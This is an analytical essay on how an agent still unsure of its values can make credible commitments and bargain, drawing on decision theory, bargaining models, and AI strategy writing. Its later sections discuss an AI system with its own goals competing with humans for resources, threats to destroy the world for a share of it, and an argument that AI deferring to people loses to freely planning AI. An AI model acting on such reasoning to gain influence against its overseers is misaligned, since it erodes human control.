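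In *Assure and Threaten*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1994) argues that reason doesn't have to be outwitted in this way. He adapts an example from Hume. One farmer's crops will ripen before his neighbour's, and both would do better if they helped each other harvest. But the first farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once he has been helped, he gains nothing by helping in return. The neighbour foresees this, so each harvests alone. The first farmer could get help by sincerely assuring his neighbour that he will return it, but he can't be sincere if he believes he will have sufficient reason to break his word.

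Gauthier concludes that we should judge a way of deliberating by all its effects on a person's life, including the agreements it makes possible. A farmer who deliberates in a way that lets him keep his word does better than one who doesn't, so it is rational for him to keep it. Gauthier applies the same reasoning to Gregory Kavka's puzzle, in which a donor gives you a million dollars if, at midnight, you sincerely intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and you get the money before you would have to drink it. Kavka thought that drinking would be irrational, but Gauthier thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

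He thinks you should keep a commitment if, when the time comes, you expect to be better off keeping it than if you had never made it. Otherwise you may break it. For example, you may break a promise to meet a friend if you made it forgetting that you needed the time to prepare for an important interview. But if you offer $100 for something that its owner would have sold for $50, you should still pay the $100, provided the thing is worth that much to you.

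This test supports some bargaining rules more strongly than others. An agent that has agreed to an equal division is usually better off than it would have been with no agreement, so it has reason to respect the other side's half. But an agent acts on a refusal to pay extortion only after the refusal has failed to deter someone. If Bob refuses to pay $1,000 and loses $10,000, he would have done better to have no rule and pay. Gauthier found this flaw in threats, so he narrowed his earlier defence of deterrence.

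A threat or refusal that would not be rational to carry out on its own can be rational to carry out as part of a general policy. Gauthier's example is a firm that retaliates whenever competitors cut prices. The firm may lose money on one retaliation and still be better off than if it had never had the policy. Bob's refusal would be rational in the same way if the policy spared him at least ten payments of $1,000, counting the present one. Gauthier excludes what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would lose the agent more if carried out than the whole policy could ever gain.

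Whether a loss is apocalyptic depends on the agent's values. In the wetland example, the loss from refusing a threat was 5 times the demand under one candidate and 200 times under the other. If an agent known to pay would have faced a demand every second period, the policy of refusing makes up for the loss of the wetland in 10 periods under the first candidate and in 400 under the second. A rival that expects the agent to settle on the second candidate can therefore expect it to abandon the rule, even if the agent is perfectly rational by Gauthier's standard.

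### When bad luck means a change of values

Another of Gauthier's examples comes closer to the undecided agent's position. Suppose the first farmer isn't sure that exchanging help will benefit him. There is an 80 per cent chance that it will be worth 8 to him and a 20 per cent chance that it will be worth nothing, compared with 5 if neither helps. The exchange is worth 6.4 to him on average, so he would like to promise his help. But if he will keep the promise only if the exchange turns out to benefit him, his neighbour can expect 8 from helping him and 9 from working alone, so the neighbour declines.

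An undecided agent might promise its rivals that it will keep a rule unless it rejects the rule on reflection. Even if the agent is 80 per cent sure that it won't reject the rule, the rivals may be right to turn down the bargain.

The farmer could adopt a policy of keeping all such promises, since his gains from the good ones would outweigh his losses from the bad ones. This works less well when the uncertainty is about values, because the good and bad outcomes may not average out. A farmer who makes fifty of these promises will regret about ten, but an agent that makes fifty agreements and then concludes that preservation matters more than growth may regret all fifty at once. By Gauthier's test, it would then have reason to break them all. Gauthier acknowledges that people sometimes reasonably change their minds because their values have changed, but he leaves such cases for another occasion.

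An agent could reduce this risk by varying its agreements, so that it would approve of some of them whichever candidate values it settled on. Rivals would find the agent easier to believe if they could see that no single conclusion would turn it against most of its commitments.

### Following the plan that looked best beforehand

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a stricter way of keeping to plans, which he called resolute choice. A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out because it adopted that plan. McClennen contrasted this with sophisticated choice, in which an agent predicts what it will prefer later and considers only the plans it will then be willing to carry out. If the first farmer were resolute, he would help his neighbour even in the unlucky case.

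Updateless policies apply a similar idea. In the usual example, someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $100. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000, but only if he has worked out that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses you $100. An updateless agent pays because it still judges policies by the probabilities it had before the toss. It knows the coin landed heads, but it also counts what its policy would have earned on tails.

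An agent like this has little temptation to break its rule, because when it adopted the rule it had already allowed for the possibility that following it would leave the agent worse off. Gauthier once held a similar view, but gave it up because he could not see how carrying out a failed threat served an agent's aim once the agent knew that making the threat had been a mistake.

An updateless policy is only as good as the probabilities it is based on, though, and an agent in a commitment race may fix those probabilities after very little thought. The agent may have missed some possibilities altogether.

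### Discovering a possibility that was missed

In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what a committed agent should do when it discovers such a possibility. They use a version of Chicken in which Alice plays against a predictor who moves first but can foresee exactly how she will respond. Alice gets 0 if he swerves and she drives straight on, −1 if he drives on and she swerves, and −10 if they crash.

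The predictor drives on if he foresees that Alice would swerve in response, and swerves if he foresees that she would drive on whatever he did. So her best policy seems to be never to swerve.

Suppose that some predictors are "crazy" and always drive on. If the probability of meeting one is p, a policy of never swerving gives Alice −10p on average. A policy of swerving whenever the predictor drives on gives her −1. She should therefore refuse to swerve only if p is below one tenth.

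In the case that interests Macé and colleagues, Alice has not thought of crazy predictors when she adopts the policy of never swerving, and she believes the predictor will never drive on. Then she sees him drive on, and the possibility of crazy predictors occurs to her.

A *closed-minded* agent ignores the discovery, drives on and crashes. An agent that updates in the ordinary way swerves, because a normal predictor would have swerved and so this one is almost certainly crazy. An *open-minded* updateless agent asks what probability it should have given to crazy predictors at the start, had it thought of them, and follows the policy that would have been best then. If Alice decides that the probability should have been 5 per cent, never swerving was worth −0.5 and swerving −1, so she drives on even though a crash is now certain. If she decides that it should have been 50 per cent, never swerving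 was worth −5, so she swerves.

An agent can therefore be justified in revising a commitment when it discovers a new possibility, but not when it only gets evidence about which of the known possibilities is true. If Alice had already considered crazy predictors and given them a probability of 5 per cent, seeing one drive towards her would not justify a revision. Macé and colleagues think that agents should perhaps also revise their commitments when they discover better principles for assigning probabilities. They leave open whether an agent should be open-minded about its values in the same way, which is the most important question for an undecided agent.

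An open-minded agent can be exploited. A normal predictor may foresee that Alice will swerve once she has thought of crazy predictors, and drive on to give her the idea. She then gets −1 instead of the 0 that a closed-minded Alice would have got from him. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always avoid this kind of exploitation and also follow the policy that would have been best at the start. They considered an agent that refuses to change its mind when doing so would make it exploitable. In this game, that agent would never swerve and would crash into every crazy predictor, so they prefer the exploitable one.

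A critic objected that any way of revoking a commitment loses value. The researchers replied that this depends on which probabilities we use to measure it. If Alice now thinks she should have given crazy predictors a probability of one half, being open-minded loses her 1 when she meets a normal predictor and saves her 9 when she meets a crazy one. If she had known about crazy predictors from the start, she would have chosen the same policy, and normal predictors would have taken the same advantage of it.

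That is a good answer to the charge that open-minded agents are irrational. But it also means a normal predictor can be right to disbelieve Alice when she says she will never swerve.

### Rivals who choose what the agent discovers

Kokotajlo doubts that open-mindedness solves commitment races. If agents revise their policies on discovering strategies they hadn't imagined, each has a reason to commit to some strange strategy so that the others will discover it and adapt. The agents would then be racing to influence one another's starting assumptions. He also thinks an agent that gives in to threats could defend itself as an open-minded one does, by saying it would have chosen to give in had it foreseen the threat.

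He grants that it may be harder to influence what an agent thinks it should have assumed than to influence what it believes now. If an agent has already allowed for an opponent's strange behaviour, seeing that behaviour won't make it revise its assumptions. But he wants to see how much of the problem this removes. He also questions whether an agent can separate evidence from reasoning clearly enough. Even if it never acts on new evidence, it still learns by thinking, and may work out something about its rivals that puts it at a disadvantage.

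Macé and colleagues answer that others can gain only by making the agent aware of things it would have wanted to consider anyway. This answer is more reassuring about predictors than about values. Suppose a rival threatens the wetland and also sends the agent the best available argument that wetlands are irreplaceable. In the earlier calculation, the agent should stop refusing threats if it gives that view a weight above 1/13. The argument may well justify that much weight, whatever the rival's motive for sending it. But the agent should also consider that the rival looked for arguments on only one side and would have withheld any it found on the other.

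Soto argued in 2024 that this trade-off is unavoidable. The more an agent lets its actions depend on what it learns, the better it can adapt, but the more its rivals can steer it. Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, since it can learn anything and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the agent still has to decide which facts its actions will depend on, and that the right choice depends on its starting beliefs. In his view, open-minded policies don't remove the trade-off, though they may help identify partial commitments that look safe given what we now know.

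An undecided agent is therefore unlikely to make its rules completely credible without giving up some ability to learn, so it matters how much the agent gains from being partly credible.

### What partial credibility is worth

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, provide a way to calculate whether an agent that may change its mind will be believed. In their model, two players divide a pie of size 1. Each player may be immovable, meaning he always demands the same share and rejects anything less. A player who is not immovable can give in but can also pretend to be immovable. If the two demands add up to more than 1, both players hold out until one concedes.

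Suppose an undecided agent and its rival each demand 0.6 and discount the future at 10 per cent a year. By conceding, either could have 0.4 now. Waiting costs a player 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 per year, because the 0.4 comes later. But if the other side concedes first, the player gets 0.6 instead of 0.4, a gain of 0.2. A player is willing to go on waiting, and equally willing to concede, only if the other concedes at a rate of 0.04/0.2 = 0.2 per year. In general, player i concedes at the rate

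λᵢ = rⱼ(1 − αᵢ)/(αᵢ + αⱼ − 1),

where αᵢ and αⱼ are the two demands and rⱼ is the other player's discount rate.

As the years pass without a concession, each side becomes more confident that the other is immovable. If the agent at first thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival is immovable, it becomes certain after −ln(0.1)/0.2, or about 11.5, years. If the rival at first thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that the agent is immovable, it becomes certain after about 23 years. But in equilibrium, both must become certain at the same moment. If the agent became certain first, it would give in at that moment, and the rival, expecting this, would stop conceding shortly before.

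The agent has to make up the difference by giving in at the start with a probability of 90 per cent. If it doesn't give in, the chance that it is immovable rises from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, and the two can continue on equal terms. The payoff formula in Levin's lecture notes on the model, *Bargaining and Reputation* (2006), therefore gives the rival an expected payoff of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. The agent expects 0.40, which it could have had by conceding at once.

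The table shows what happens if the agent changes its credibility or its demand. The rival always demands 0.6 and has a 10 per cent chance of being immovable. The expectations are for players who are free to concede.

| Agent's demand | Chance that the agent is immovable | Who gives in at once | Agent expects | Rival expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1% | Agent, 90% of the time | 0.40 | 0.58 |
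| 0.6 | 10% | Nobody | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 20% | Rival, 50% of the time | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 10% | Rival, 37% of the time | 0.44 | 0.50 |

If the agent makes itself as credible as the rival, it eliminates the rival's gain of 0.18 but gains nothing itself. Together the two expect 0.80 and lose the rest through delay. The agent gains from demanding 0.6 only if it is more credible than the rival, and the rival has the same reason to become more credible than the agent.

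The last row is more encouraging for a rule of fair division. If the agent demands only half, the rival can get 0.50 by accepting immediately, so it gains nothing by holding out for 0.6. But this works only if the agent is credible. If the rival thought the agent had only a 1 per cent chance of being immovable, the agent would still give in at once 82 per cent of the time, and the rival would again expect 0.58.

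Patience can make up for weak credibility. If the agent's discount rate were 5 per cent instead of 10, the rival would concede only half as fast, and the agent would take 23 years to become certain that the rival was immovable. The rival would take the same 23 years to become certain about an agent with a 1 per cent chance of being immovable, so neither would have to give in at the start. A civilization that expects to reflect for a century may well be patient in this sense, but it would lose that advantage if the rival was settling the disputed land in the meantime.

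How much an agent loses from a credibility gap depends on the kind of bargaining. *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* (Tatur) models a negotiation with no long standoff. Each side tries to commit to a price, and the attempt works with some small probability. A side whose attempt fails is free to insist or compromise, and if both compromise, they meet somewhere in between. Similarly, in a 2015 German wage dispute, a union demanded 5.5 per cent, employers offered 2.2 and they settled on 3.4. When both probabilities are tiny, the division depends on their ratio. Suppose the rival's attempts work ten times as often as the agent's. If both value each slice of the pie equally and haggle equally well, the agent gets only about one eleventh of it.

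In Abreu and Gul's model, bargaining strength depends on the logarithm of each side's probability of being immovable, so a tenfold gap matters less as both probabilities get smaller. If the agent has a one in ten million chance of being immovable and its rival has a one in a million chance, the agent can match the strength of a rival demanding 0.6 by demanding about 0.53. An undecided agent should therefore worry more about a quick, permanent settlement than about a long standoff, in which it can build a reputation by holding out.

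Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the Abreu-Gul model in the laboratory and found broadly consistent results. Participants imitated the obstinate bargainers that the researchers had introduced. But the model's players never change what they want, as this agent might. If holding out for ten years gives the agent time to discover that it would be happy with 0.4, the rival has less reason to take its persistence as a sign that it will never concede.

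### Binding the rule but not the values

An agent could hold its bargaining policy, π, fixed in several ways while remaining free to revise its values, v. The simplest is to rely on its reputation. Tatur notes that a reputation deters an agent from breaking its word only if someone who will matter later is watching and the agent can't find a respectable excuse. Contracts have a similar weakness, because a court may accept a reason for not enforcing them.

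In May 2015, the Greek prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, declared to a large audience that there was no chance his government would back down on pensions and labour law. In July he signed a preliminary agreement that included pension cuts and labour market reforms, in return for an 86 billion euro rescue package. Most observers had not expected Greece to keep its position. Tatur suggests that such declarations can still be useful because they influence where the later compromise begins.

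Reputation is an especially weak reason to believe an agent whose values may change, because the agent may stop caring about the dealings in which a good name would help. It would then have as little use for a good name as the farmer who is about to leave for Florida. Rivals can't rule this out by looking at its record, which it built before any change in its values.

Delegation, as in Schelling's example of the board that cannot meet, doesn't depend on what the agent will care about later. An undecided civilization could give its negotiators a fixed rule and keep them separate from the people deliberating about values. The deliberators could then change their minds without weakening the negotiators' position. But a rival will try to appeal to the deliberators directly, so they must be unable to dismiss the negotiators or change their instructions during a dispute. The negotiators may also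 develop interests of their own, and an agent that hasn't settled its values can't easily tell whether they are serving it badly.

An AI system could put its rule in one of the readable programs described earlier. This is more convincing than a promise, since rivals can check how the program responds to a threat and whether it accepts invented excuses. But rivals also need to know that the system can't replace the program tomorrow, so auditing the current version does little to reassure them unless they can also audit how the system makes changes.

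The agent could instead allow changes but delay them. Suppose Bob can repeal his rule against paying threateners only after twelve months' notice. Alice must then keep her threat alive for a year before he can pay. If that costs her $50 a month, she spends $600 whether or not he pays. Her threat is now worth making only if she thinks he is more than 73 per cent likely to repeal the rule and pay, up from one third. The delay also gives Bob time to check whether a new argument still convinces him after he has heard the replies and, if the argument came from Alice, to find out why she chose it.

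Delay does little against a threat if Alice loses nothing by waiting. In that case, the agent does better with the stricter rule suggested earlier, under which a repeal applies only to later disputes. But the agent could not then rescue the wetland if it concluded during the dispute that the wetland was irreplaceable.

These devices work better together. Negotiators could apply a published rule that the deliberating body could amend only after a delay. One proposed design for AI systems has a similar structure. A slow-learning part chooses policies and a faster part follows them for a long time, so the system can change its mind but rivals can't quickly change it. This structure makes the rule binding enough to deal with much of the temptation and most argued exceptions, but it can only slow down sincere reflection. If the rule takes the agent's values as an input, as the Nash solution does,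 the agent can also obey the rule and still change its claims by reporting new values.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had publicly promised to pause the development of its models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its main safety commitments, took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that promise. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy relies instead on risk reports and roadmaps for safety work.

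The new condition reflects the familiar argument that a company that pauses alone loses ground to competitors that carry on, and that if they are less careful, the world may be no safer. By Gauthier's test, a promise to pause anyway is foolish once its maker sees that keeping it would serve its aims worse than never having made it. The obvious criticism is that a promise to pause matters most when competitors are close behind, since a company that is far ahead loses little by pausing. On this view, Anthropic gave up the promise in the cases where it was most needed.

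Outsiders can't easily tell whether the company yielded to temptation or changed its mind for good reasons. When competition increases, the company has more to lose by pausing, and the argument against pausing alone also becomes stronger, so we would expect the same revision at about the same time under either explanation. An undecided agent will face this problem whenever its reflection leads to a conclusion that happens to suit it.

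Anthropic could make the change because it controlled the document, and little besides its reputation held it to the old wording. It would have lost less credibility if the pledge had included the exception for close competition from the start. The pledge would have sounded weaker, but competitors and governments could have planned around it, and the company could have kept it when competition became closer. An agent that can foresee which discoveries would make it abandon a rule should name them when it announces the rule, before any rival has a reason to bring them about.

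## Trades that depend on knowing what one wants

However credible an undecided agent's rules are, they help it more in deciding which demands to resist than in deciding which good offers to accept. The argument's first premise was that the agent is at a disadvantage because it lacks commitments, not because it lacks settled values. We can test this by checking whether the agent still does worse in bargaining where nobody makes threats or commits to anything in advance.

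### Trading across issues

When two parties disagree about several things, both can often gain if each gives way on what it cares about less. Negotiators call this logrolling. *What is Logrolling?*, a guide from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, gives the example of a community group that wants to stop a business from clearing two parcels of land. The group values parcel A more because it has a greater variety of species, so it should concede more on parcel B to save more of A. Logrolling requires a negotiator to know her own priorities as well as the other side's. If the group hadn't decided whether it cared about species or about having somewhere to walk, it might not know which parcel to give up.

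People with different moral views can gain in the same way. Ord, in *Moral Trade*, compares them to two children who would each rather eat the other's packed lunch. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives an example on a much larger scale. Suppose most people have ordinary moral views and would be content with a flourishing Milky Way, while a minority are total utilitarians, who want as much total wellbeing as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other galaxy within reach, each gets almost everything it wants. An agent undecided between these two views can't safely take either side of the deal, because taking the Milky Way would give up nearly everything that matters on the utilitarian view, and taking the other galaxies would give up the only one that matters much on the ordinary view.

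Forethought, a research organization that studies the long-term effects of AI, expects these gains to be small when both sides always want more resources and each has a very specific best use for them. In its example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but disagree about which deity to worship, so they have less to offer each other than either has to offer Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. An agent that can't choose between Annie's deity and Bob's can still make a deal with Claudia, because it would give up wilderness in exchange for temples in either case. Its indecision is a problem only when the values it is considering differ on what to give up.

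### Two assets

Suppose an agent and a rival are dividing two assets, X and Y. The rival values X at 8 and Y at 2. The agent thinks it is equally likely to value X at 2 and Y at 8, or X at 8 and Y at 2. Half of an asset is worth half as much as the whole.

| Arrangement | Agent, if it prefers Y | Agent, if it prefers X | Agent's average | Rival's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split both assets equally | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
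| Agent takes Y now, rival takes X | 8 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Split now, agent may swap halves later | 8 | 5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

If the agent knew it preferred Y, it would take Y and get 8. If it knew it preferred X, it would have nothing to trade, since the rival also prefers X, and would get 5 from an equal split. An agent with settled values would therefore average 6.5, while an undecided agent that has to make a deal now averages 5, whether it splits the assets or takes Y.

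Nobody in this example has made a threat or a prior commitment, so the first premise is false for this part of the disadvantage. This part isn't obviously small. The agent loses 1.5 out of 6.5, or 23 per cent, compared with the fifth of its fair share that it lost when it yielded to a rival that demanded 60 units out of 100. Both figures come from invented numbers, and the loss in this example shrinks as the candidates become more alike. If every 8 were a 6 and every 2 were a 4, the agent would lose only 0.5.

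### An option to trade later

In the third arrangement, the two sides split both assets now, but the agent keeps a binding right to exchange its half of X for the rival's half of Y. If the agent concludes that it prefers Y, it swaps, and each side ends up with 8. Otherwise both keep their halves.

The option recovers the agent's whole loss of 1.5 if waiting does no harm. If the agent deliberates for half of the assets' useful life, the option recovers only 0.75, because in the meantime both sides hold halves that they might prefer to exchange. The Program on Negotiation describes a similar waste when a divorcing couple can't agree on who gets a few items, which then sit in storage indefinitely.

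Unlike the Nash solution, the option gives the agent no reason to misreport its values, because the agent reports nothing. It reveals its preference by choosing whether to swap, and if it swapped against its real preference, it would end up with 2 instead of 5.

The rival would still rather trade immediately, since it would get 8 instead of an expected 6.5. The two sides together expect 13 in either case, so the option moves 1.5 from the rival to the agent. A rival that doesn't want to grant the option could offer Y and a slice of X instead. It could give up as much as three sixteenths of X without doing worse than under the option, and the agent would then expect about 5.94. The agent should accept that offer if it thinks the rival is less than 62.5 per cent likely to honour the swap.

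Once the agent asks to swap, the rival knows that the agent now values its half of X at only 1. The rival could refuse the agreed exchange and offer slightly more than an eighth of Y, which is also worth 1 to the agent. If the agent accepted, it would end up with barely more than 5, while the rival would get almost 8.75 instead of 8. The agent can guard against this by fixing the terms at half for half from the start, which doesn't require knowing its values. But this protects the agent only while the rival is bound by the terms. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that the promise lapses, perhaps because the rival's government changes. An agent that expects to deliberate for more than nine years should take the slice of X.

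Forethought suggests that superintelligent AI could make "iron-clad contracts" possible. An undecided agent would benefit from these more than most, because the trades it wants are further in the future.

### Flexible influence

If no rival will grant an option, the agent could acquire things that are useful whatever it decides, such as money, energy and knowledge. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) considers how well this would work if humans who don't yet know what they want controlled 99 per cent of resources, and an AI system that already knows it has goals of its own and what they are controlled 1 per cent.

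Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, starts from an argument by Jessica Taylor. If humans hold 99 per cent of resources, they can be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI system. If every group can acquire influence as effectively as the AI system does, then by symmetry each should end up with as much influence, and humans should keep 99 per cent of it. The argument relies on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, a name taken from game theory. The assumption is that for any strategy the AI system could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains a similar amount of *flexible influence*, which is influence they can decide later how to use. For example, if the AI system gets rich by building factories, the humans' own AI can build factories too and give the profits to the humans.

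If this is right, an undecided agent can compete for resources without settled values and needs them only when it spends those resources. But Christiano's argument requires the humans to have AI systems that seek flexible influence as competently as the rival seeks its goal, which he thinks is the condition most likely to fail. It also requires the strategy to consist mainly of gathering resources. A manoeuvre in a parliament with obscure rules, for example, may advance one set of values and have no equivalent for another. And although a majority can copy a minority's strategies, the reverse isn't always possible, because collaborating with people who share your values works only if there are enough of them.

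Finally, the humans can't spend too much on other things. If they put only a tenth of their resources into influencing the future and the AI system puts in all of its own, the AI system's share of that influence rises from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent.

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He concludes that it "isn't really true" but is close enough to the truth to be a useful starting point.

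### Where copying a rival fails

Several of these failures affect undecided agents in particular. For example, an agent whose goal is "whatever these people eventually decide" has to keep those people alive and protect them from manipulation. A rival can threaten them with an engineered plague or try to change what they want. A rival that already has a fixed goal may have no comparable weakness, though its machines may depend on infrastructure that is also easy to damage.

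Agents that can state their goals precisely may also find it easier to combine, because they can write down a compromise between their goals and pursue it together. People who only want flexible influence can't do that, but they can pool their resources and either divide the proceeds or hold a lottery for control of the pool. Christiano expects these methods to work fairly well.

Threats are harder to copy. In his example, 1 per cent of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The other 99 per cent have no equivalent threat to make and could only fall back on a rule of refusing extortion. He had no firm view on how serious this problem was.

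In the discussion of Christiano's post, Wei Dai, who first described updateless decision theory, objected that different goals need different resources. A rival may use up things that humans would have valued to get what it values. If humans copy this strategy before they know their goals, they may find out too late what they have destroyed. Dai then set the objection aside, because Christiano meant the strategy only for an interim period, perhaps a thousand years, before anyone used most of the universe's resources. That is a good answer for distant galaxies but a poor one for the wetland, because an agent that drains it to build solar farms, as its rivals are doing, can't use the electricity to bring back the species that lived there.

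Dai also suggested that the most effective way to gain resources might involve causing great suffering, and that a rival might choose such a method so that decent agents couldn't follow. Christiano wasn't sure this was possible.

Their longest disagreement was about AI systems that defer to people. Dai thought such a system would have trouble competing with one that plans freely for the long term, because people make mistakes and fail to see which resources will matter. He compared this to playing chess against a superhuman machine. You may know your opponent is taking better positions, but you can't do much about it unless you let your own machine choose the moves and play to win.

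Christiano replied that the people could ask for something broad, such as influence they can use later to get what they want. An AI system that understood nothing else about them could still look for a strategy useful for a variety of long-term goals. Dai objected that this instruction is much broader than those Christiano had relied on elsewhere to argue that deferential systems are safe. They didn't resolve this. An undecided agent has to make the same choice between narrow and broad instructions for any delegate it appoints.

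### Resources taken without negotiation

A bargaining rule offers no protection against a rival that takes what it wants without bargaining. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson describes how a country might come to dominate without attacking anyone or breaking an international norm. One way is to take unclaimed resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would have far more energy than all other countries combined.

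Another way is to grow faster. In Davidson's simplest model, AI lets an economy turn its output into more labour, and larger economies grow faster according to

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is starting output and k is a constant. A bloc that begins with 60 per cent of world output would have 86 per cent by the time it had grown tenfold, and 98 per cent by the time it had grown a hundredfold. This assumes that the two sides neither trade nor copy each other's technology. Davidson thinks that copying would be hard to prevent and that a leader could outgrow everyone else only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop it.

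The post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* gives rough estimates for a race to put solar panels in orbit around the Sun, where each generation of panels powers the mining and manufacture of the next. A second country starting four years late would have to invest about 80 times as much as the first did at the start, so a $500 million project would take $40 billion to match. The post calls the model behind these figures subjective. One commenter replied that rivals with the same technology would never wait even a year to begin. This is reassuring about ordinary rivals, but an agent that has stopped to reflect on its values might wait.

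How much the agent loses this way depends on whether an early lead lasts. It may lose very little if latecomers can copy the leader's methods and still find resources to claim, but nearly everything if the first claimant can shut others out. In the second case, a pact against such claims helps only if the agent can detect a breach in time. The loss also depends on what the agent does while it deliberates. The civilization that spent a century reflecting lost territory to its neighbour because it stopped expanding, though it could have done both at once. It would have had a good reason to stop only if expansion itself was a harm under some of its candidate values.

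### Opportunities that expire

Even an agent with no rivals can lose resources by waiting, though for the largest resources the loss is tiny. The expansion of the universe carries about three galaxies a year permanently beyond our reach, so we would lose about 300 during a century of reflection, or roughly one part in 55 million of the space we could still affect. Christiano similarly argues that colonizing space a few decades sooner matters little, because astronomical events take so much longer.

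Other opportunities disappear much faster. A species may die out in ten years, and people alive now can benefit only from decisions made in their lifetimes. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, with a rapid series of decisions that are hard to reverse. If so, an agent that deliberates at the usual human pace could miss most of them, even if that pace would have been fast enough in a slower century.

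Good bargains can expire too. Many people have some wants that a modest amount of wealth would satisfy, and others that grow with whatever they have. Forethought points out that if they bargained now, they might get most of what they want with fairly little wealth. Once they are very rich, they will have satisfied the first kind and will be bargaining over the second, which is much harder to satisfy. A neighbour that would give up its claim to a distant galaxy today in return for comfort and security may refuse any such offer in fifty years.

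Dai added that the deadline may depend on how much an agent has thought rather than on the date, as in a commitment race. Lukas Finnveden replied that only thinking relevant to bargaining brings the deadline closer. For example, an agent can design better cooling systems for its computers without weakening its position. The same is probably true of much reflection on final values, though an agent that asks how much it should sacrifice for them is also working out when it would give in.

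The agent can reduce its losses by answering its most urgent questions first. It can safely decide later how to use distant galaxies, but it needs to decide soon whether the wetland's species matter for their own sake, perhaps with less confidence than it would like.
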